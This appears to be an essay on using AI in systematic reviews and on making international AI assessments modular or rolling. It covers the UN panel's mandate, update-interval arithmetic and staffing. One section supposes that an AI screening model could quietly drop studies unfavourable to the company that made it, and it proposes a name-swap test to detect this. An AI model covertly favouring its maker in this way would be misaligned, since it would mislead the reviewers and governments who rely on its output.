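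AI can also add fake papers to the research it is supposed to sort. A 2025 comment in *Nature*, excerpted in The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, calls such papers "an existential crisis" for evidence synthesis. Fast screening is of little use if it lets them through, though Cochrane's editor-in-chief thinks AI is good at detecting fraud and tracking retracted papers.

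### What the review organisations allow

Cochrane and JBI in health, the Campbell Collaboration in social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set most of the standards for systematic reviews. In late 2025 they published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). Under it, authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI, and should fully report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. The *Position statement* also supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations.

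Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. RAISE guidance from 2026, which Cochrane reproduces, sorts tools into five categories:

- **Acceptable:** authors may use the output directly if they allow for its limitations. Software that suggests search terms is one example.
- **Human check required:** a person reads the whole output and corrects it. This covers help with drafting a protocol.
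- **Validation required:** authors first show that the tool performs well enough in their own review.
- **Exploratory:** the output may supplement an established method but not replace it.
- **Not acceptable:** the limitations are too serious for authors to rely on the output.

An AI agent that searches the literature is acceptable for getting an early sense of a subject, but not for the formal search.

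Farhad Shokraneh, who specialises in systematic reviews, told The New Republic that the recommendations cover what to do but not how. Researchers also seem to rarely follow the spirit of the recommendations. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that studies of such models seldom included safeguards that readers could verify. Cao, who built otto-SR, co-authored the paper.

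### Do the AI assessments use these tools?

Neither AI body appears to have disclosed any use of language models. In the acknowledgements of the February 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues thank a named person for help with the quality and format of citations, but mention no AI tools. The UN panel's account of how it wrote its July report lists meetings and names three people who helped with editing and drafting, but mentions no software. People working on either report may still have used a chatbot. A sentence about AI use in each report, as the *Position statement* asks of reviewers, would make this clear.

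The UN panel would have benefited from more automatic checking. At least eleven works appear more than once in its list of 386 references. Two entries with different authors and titles give the same web address, which belongs to a single conference paper, so at least one of them is wrong. People in a hurry make such mistakes even without AI, and a simple program could have flagged these in seconds.

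### The delays that remain

Screening takes less working time than people often assume. At half a minute per abstract, two people who each read 10,000 abstracts need 83 hours apiece, or about two working weeks. Saving 41 minutes on each of 40 studies frees another 27 hours. The medical reviews that Borah's team followed took 67 weeks on average. Reviewers fit the work around other jobs, so automation saves more calendar time than these hours, but much of the 67 weeks would remain.

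Faster searching does even less to shorten the publication lag, because that lag starts when the search ends. At the IPCC, most of it is spent finishing the draft and getting governments' approval. However, a model could run one more search in the last week before publication. For the February 2026 safety report, such a search could have found METR's new five-hour time horizon, and the team could have added a note like the one on o3.

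Someone would still have to judge what the new result meant. A model could have proposed Bengio's explanation of why AI tools slowed some programmers down. But experts disagree about how much current AI would help someone build a biological weapon, and a fluent summary can hide that disagreement from an official who wants to know which experts hold which view and why.

Drafting reports faster with AI does not help reviewers read them faster. A ministry with one climate specialist would gain nothing from receiving three AI-assisted drafts at once. Using models to sort comments looks more promising than using them to search. The IPCC's physical science volume received about 78,000 comments, and a model could group the ones that make the same point and draft replies for authors to correct. Software could not have settled the argument over the dates of the IPCC's next reports, because governments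 disagree about what the dates should achieve.

Cochrane's chief executive, Soares-Weiser, argues in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that keeping people's trust in evidence now matters as much as producing reliable evidence. Governments accept an assessment partly because they know who wrote it and had a chance to nominate some of the experts. A model can't take responsibility for a conclusion as those experts can.

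### Assessing AI companies with their own products

Cochrane's editor-in-chief objects that private companies developed most of the available tools, and that nobody can check whether a closed tool favours trials with good results for one drug company. The conflict of interest is more direct in AI assessments. If the UN panel had used an OpenAI model to select sources on OpenAI's agents, it would have chosen its evidence with a tool made by the company it was assessing.

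AI companies already take part in the assessments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the February 2026 safety report. The writers can see a reviewer's comment and reject it, but they never see a study that a screening tool has left out. The tests above give no evidence that any model favours its maker, but none of them looked for it.

A small bias would be hard to detect by counting the studies a model misses. Suppose it misses 5% of studies favourable to its maker and 10% of unfavourable ones. With 200 studies of each kind, the difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so a significance test would fail to detect it about half the time. A better test is to swap the company names in each abstract and see whether the model's decision changes. This removes most of the differences between studies that would otherwise hide a bias.

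Using models from rival companies would also help, as would using an open model that others can download and run again later, but neither fully solves the problem. Rivals may share an interest in playing down risks common to all AI, and companies make most of the open models too. It is probably safest to let models add studies to the review but have a human check any they would remove, at least for studies of AI companies. This would save less time, but critics have already attacked the UN panel over its donors, as Ahmed reported, and would surely ask who made its software.

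## What would a rolling or modular AI assessment look like?

Faster searching helps little if a new result can't be published until the rest of a 200-page report is ready. In a modular assessment, authors publish the chapters separately, each on its own timetable. In a rolling one, they revise a standing text when the evidence changes instead of writing a new edition. Proposals to assess AI in one or both of these ways predate the UN panel.

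### Three designs

The UN Secretary-General convened a group of experts on AI governance in October 2023. Two months later, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* proposed an expert process similar to the IPCC, but with new findings "say every six months". The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) replaced that single rhythm with three products:

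- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties
- quarterly digests of research on how AI could help to achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks and gaps in governance

The quarterly digests would have covered a subject that changes fairly slowly, because evidence on whether AI improves health care or farming comes mostly from field studies, which take a long time. Risks change faster, but between annual reports they would have been covered only if someone decided that a report was needed.

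Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, doubted that one organisation could do all this. The paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They argued that involving more governments makes a report more acceptable but slower, and that governments may water down uncertain findings such as forecasts. They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would spend several years on a broad one, written with governments, as IPCC reports are. Another body would publish a narrow one on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and independent scientists would control its text. The two teams could share advisers and staff, but the slow report should never delay the fast one.

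Governments took only part of this advice. The AI Safety Report continues as a narrow annual report, but the UN panel also reports annually and is also run by scientists, so neither process produces a slower report written with governments. Pouget and colleagues had warned that scientists leading a UN process might say less about AI risks and still lack the legitimacy of government involvement. But they conceded that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, and the IPCC's deadlock over dates supports that doubt.

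The most detailed modular design came during the negotiations on the UN panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later, making eight regular publications a year. The groups could also issue special reports in less than six months. A separate expert committee would combine the groups' findings in an annual report.

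Working groups would publish each report as a draft as soon as they approved it, and as a final version after consulting the expert committee. Like a preprint, the draft would shorten the publication lag but could contain uncorrected errors.

Only the annual report would go to a council of 40 governments. Any government could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text or approving the report would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes. Blocking a report would therefore take 14 governments, whereas a few determined ones can do it at the IPCC.

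### What survived the UN negotiations

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the panel's mandate. The timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists five readings of the first full draft alone. The table shows how the panel's tasks changed from one text to the next.

| Text, 2025 | Regular report | Faster outputs | Updates to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | At least once a year | Specialised briefs, early warnings | At the Global Dialogue |
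| Zero draft, 19 March | Once a year | Technical briefs by working groups | At the Global Dialogue |
| First revision, 15 May | Once a year | Thematic briefs | Twice a year |
| Second revision, 4 June | Once a year | Thematic briefs | Once a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | Once a year | Thematic briefs | Up to twice a year |

The UN elements paper had the most ambitious list of tasks. It included scanning for future developments and giving early warnings about fast-changing AI technologies, neither of which is in the resolution.

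The references to speed lasted a little longer. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the March text required "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report". CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports similar wording in May. In the second revision, UN General Assembly negotiators removed "timely and responsive" and made the thematic briefs formally part of the annual report, which became the only output instead of one of several.

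Negotiators restored some flexibility three weeks later. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists additions that include working groups, consultation of outside experts and more frequent updates to governments. The fourth revision, in July, described the panel's outputs in almost the same words as the final UN General Assembly text.

The mandate therefore still allows a modular assessment but no longer requires one. The panel could, for instance, assign each working group a theme to keep up to date. A stricter mandate might not have made much difference, since only one of the six COVID-19 living reviews with a fixed schedule kept to it.

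Some governments would like more than the mandate requires. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, covers the co-chairs' first session with the General Assembly, on 19 June 2026. The European Union said that AI capabilities were evolving faster than annual reporting cycles and asked about interim advice and rapid assessments. It also suggested nine topics for briefs. Ressa named some topics that the panel had discussed, including child safety and the environment, but the co-chairs gave no schedule. At one brief a quarter, covering the EU's topics alone would take more than two years of the members' three-year terms.

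### The working parts

The proposals mostly deal with who writes what and how often. A modular assessment also needs rules for keeping its parts consistent and for warning readers when a part is out of date.

The core text explains subjects that change slowly, such as how developers train AI models and why the models are hard to test. Separate modules cover faster-changing subjects, such as what AI agents can do or which safeguards companies use. Authors replace the whole module when they update it, so readers never have to combine an update with an older text, which most living reviews require them to do.

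The core should list the module findings that each of its conclusions depends on. With such a list, METR's five-hour time horizon would have prompted Bengio's team to recheck the February 2026 conclusion on loss of control, which rested partly on agents failing at longer tasks.

**Triggers** are events that prompt authors to update a module ahead of schedule. They could include a counterexample to a statement that AI cannot do something, an outside investigation of a serious incident, or a change of at least 50% in a figure behind a headline finding. If time horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, they will grow by 50% every 2.3 to 4.1 months. That trigger alone would then lead to three to five updates a year. Raising the threshold to a doubling would reduce this to two or three.

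Morse and colleagues would have let governments and the expert committee request a special report but left the choice of topic to the chair of the working group. This protects the group from political pressure, but a busy or cautious chair could ignore an important development. A trigger written in advance makes such a development harder to ignore. The trigger should allow for measurement error, because a single estimate, such as Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66, could easily meet the threshold by chance.

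Each version needs a number, as in living reviews, and a list of changes. The list should show which findings are new, revised, withdrawn, or checked and left unchanged, a category the Key Updates lacked. It should also separate changes in the evidence from changes in method.

Comparisons between versions of an assessment are only useful if the measures stay the same. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University's Centre for Policy Research makes this point in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, arguing that governments can't tell whether an AI policy is working unless they can compare risks from year to year. When a test changes, as FrontierMath did in June 2026, authors could report scores on both the old and new tests once. Fournier-Tombs also suggests that observatories at the OECD and UNESCO could monitor risks in many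 countries and supply the panel with data, which would reduce the work needed for each update.

An expiry date marks the point after which readers should check a claim before using it. Suppose authors choose the date when the chance that a claim still holds falls to two-thirds. For claims with a half-life of six months, that date is three and a half months after the evidence cutoff, or six weeks after publication if the report comes out two months after the cutoff. For claims with a half-life of 5.5 years, it is more than three years after the cutoff. An expired claim may still be true, but readers would know that nobody has confirmed it recently.

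### How often should each part come out?

A simple formula balances the cost of updating a text against the harm from leaving it alone. Let c be the cost of one update, and suppose that the harm an old text does each month grows in proportion to its age, at a rate a. If updates come out every T months, they cost c/T a month. The text is T/2 months old on average, so it does harm of aT/2 a month. The total per month is:

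c/T + aT/2

Its derivative with respect to T is −c/T² + a/2. Setting this to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/a)

At that interval, the monthly cost of updating equals the monthly harm from old text. Because of the square root, the interval isn't very sensitive to either number. An update that costs four times as much should come out half as often.

To compare cost and harm, we can measure both in hours of expert work. Suppose a module whose claims had all failed would do as much harm each month as wasting 1,000 hours. Claims with a half-life of six months fail at about 11.6% a month at first, so *a* is about 116. With a half-life of 5.5 years, the rate is about 1.05% a month, so *a* is 10.5.

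The fast module in the table covers AI capabilities, and ten people can update it in two weeks. The slow module covers AI's effects on jobs and takes four times as much work because more outsiders review it. All these inputs are assumptions.

| | Fast module | Slow module |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one update (c) | 800 hours | 3,200 hours |
| Monthly harm per month of age (a) | 116 hours | 10.5 hours |
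| Cheapest interval (T) | 3.7 months | 25 months |
| Total per month at that interval | 430 hours | 260 hours |
| Total per month if updated yearly | 760 hours | 330 hours |
| Extra monthly harm from a two-month lag | 230 hours | 21 hours |

The claims in the fast module fail eleven times as fast, but that alone would justify updating it only 3.3 times as often. The rest of the difference in intervals comes from the cost of the updates. The timetable doesn't need to be exact. Updating the fast module every six months, as Morse and colleagues proposed for their working groups, would cost only 12% more than the best interval.

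Under the same formula, if the two modules had to come out together, the best interval would be eight months and the total about 1,000 hours a month, compared with 690 if each kept its own timetable. Splitting the report is therefore worthwhile if coordinating the parts takes less than about 310 hours a month. Splitting would save nothing if the ratio of harm to effort were the same in both modules, because their best intervals would then be equal.

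A publication lag of L months adds harm of aL a month, because the text is already L months old when it appears. This term doesn't depend on T, so a longer lag doesn't change the best interval, and publishing more often doesn't make up for the lag. Cutting the fast module's lag by a month would save 116 hours a month, or about 430 over each cycle, which would justify putting about 50% more work into each update. For the slow module, the same cut would justify only 8% more work.

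The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **The limit on harm:** harm can't keep growing once most claims have failed. With the half-life formula instead of a straight line, and no lag, the fast module's best interval rises from 3.7 to 4.4 months.
- **Uneven change:** claims about AI fail in bursts when new models come out. Triggers deal with this better than any fixed interval.
- **Uneven use:** an update just before a decision helps more than one just after it.
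- **Mistakes:** the formula treats all updates as equally reliable, but teams that publish more often may check less.
- **Readers' time:** if one official in each of the UN's 193 member states spends five hours on every update, the total cost of an update more than doubles. The fast module's best interval then rises to 5.5 months.

### Who would do the work?

Unpaid experts already find an annual report demanding. Bengio told governments in June that most panel members had two or three meetings a week, according to UN Transcripts. If each meeting lasts an hour, 40 members spend 80 to 120 hours a week in meetings, the equivalent of two or three full-time jobs. Ressa said that every member had spent much more time than expected. Asking the same people to maintain several fast modules could drive some away. Morse and colleagues expected the workload to make some experts leave after a short period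 even in their larger design.

Their remedy was to appoint outside specialists to the working groups and pair each group with an institution that would retain knowledge of how the last report was written. For the group on risks, for example, they suggested the UK's AI Security Institute. Paid staff could do much of the routine work. In the example above, the two modules together take about 345 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. If three of the panel's seven working groups maintained fast modules and four maintained slow ones, they would need about seven full-time staff.

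Seven salaries are a small sum for 193 governments, but the UN General Assembly resolution provides for support "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. The UN must make these contributions public. Critics have already questioned the panel's ties to donors, so funding from governments would be safer than funding from the AI industry. Staff can reduce the experts' workload only by finding sources, checking figures and drafting, because the experts would still have to make the judgements.

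### Could small delegations keep up?

Three fast modules of 30 pages, each updated four times a year, would total 360 pages a year, compared with 220 for the whole 2026 safety report. A large country could assign a team to each module, but a ministry with one AI specialist would struggle to read them all. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 countries had no part in any of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and many governments therefore start with little experience.

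However, these governments also have the most to lose from an outdated report. Uganda told the panel that developing countries lack the scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems, according to UN Transcripts. Countries with their own AI institutes can measure the latest models without waiting for an international report, but the rest have to rely on published figures, which will be out of date for most of the year if the report is annual.

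Short lists of changes would help with both problems. At one page per update, the specialist would have 12 pages a year to read besides the annual edition, and could turn to a full module when a decision required it. The UN could also translate 12 pages into all six official languages much more easily than 360. A government with more staff would still understand the details better, just as it would with a long annual report that comes out five days before a meeting.

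### Contradictions between modules

Modules written separately can contradict each other. One might give 10% as the starting score on a benchmark and another 19%, as the two AI assessments did for FrontierMath. A jobs module could also assume that AI agents fail at day-long tasks after the capabilities module has reported that they succeed.

The UN panel already has some protection against this. According to UN Transcripts, members can read the drafts of all seven working groups and attend any group's meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to make urgent decisions and coordinate the texts. A modular assessment would need such a group all year, along with a shared table of figures that every module uses.

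Some contradictions would remain, at least for a few weeks. That may be better than a single annual text, which can be consistent and still out of date throughout. If a new module contradicts the core, readers can see that one of them needs revising. Authors should mark such conflicts in the list of changes and say which figure is newer, so that readers don't have to find the conflicts themselves.

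Real disagreements between experts are different from outdated figures, and editors shouldn't remove disagreements just to make the modules match. Morse and colleagues wanted reports to include all credible positions, and a module that does so is less likely to contradict another.

### Losing the single agreed text

A text that keeps changing is hard to agree on, and the process of reaching agreement is useful. Pouget and colleagues argue that officials who negotiate a report build relationships that help in later talks. If several versions are in circulation, each side in a negotiation can also cite the one that suits it.

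Besides taking time, seeking consensus can lead a panel to understate its concerns. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel's consensus report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Fast modules could report newer and less settled findings, if readers can tell them apart from conclusions the whole panel supports.

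The panel could adapt its sign-off procedure to distinguish modules from the annual edition. For the July report, each member could read the finished text and have any disagreement recorded at the end, though nobody recorded one. The panel could keep that procedure for the annual edition and let a working group approve each module, giving other members a week to record dissent. Each module would carry a label showing who had approved it.

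Labels won't stop journalists from quoting a draft as the view of the UN. Releasing drafts publicly, as Morse and colleagues proposed, would give them more opportunities, and a later correction could look like a retreat under political pressure. A list of changes with the reason for each correction would help counter that impression.

Governments could agree to negotiate from the latest annual edition and use the modules for their own planning. Climate negotiators already have a similar choice between the IPCC's approved figures and the newer ones that Forster's team publishes each year. Relying on the annual edition would work well for negotiating general principles, but not for a decision that depends on what AI can do now, such as how much autonomy to allow an AI agent in a hospital. Officials making that decision would need the newest module, even if only a working group had approved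 it.
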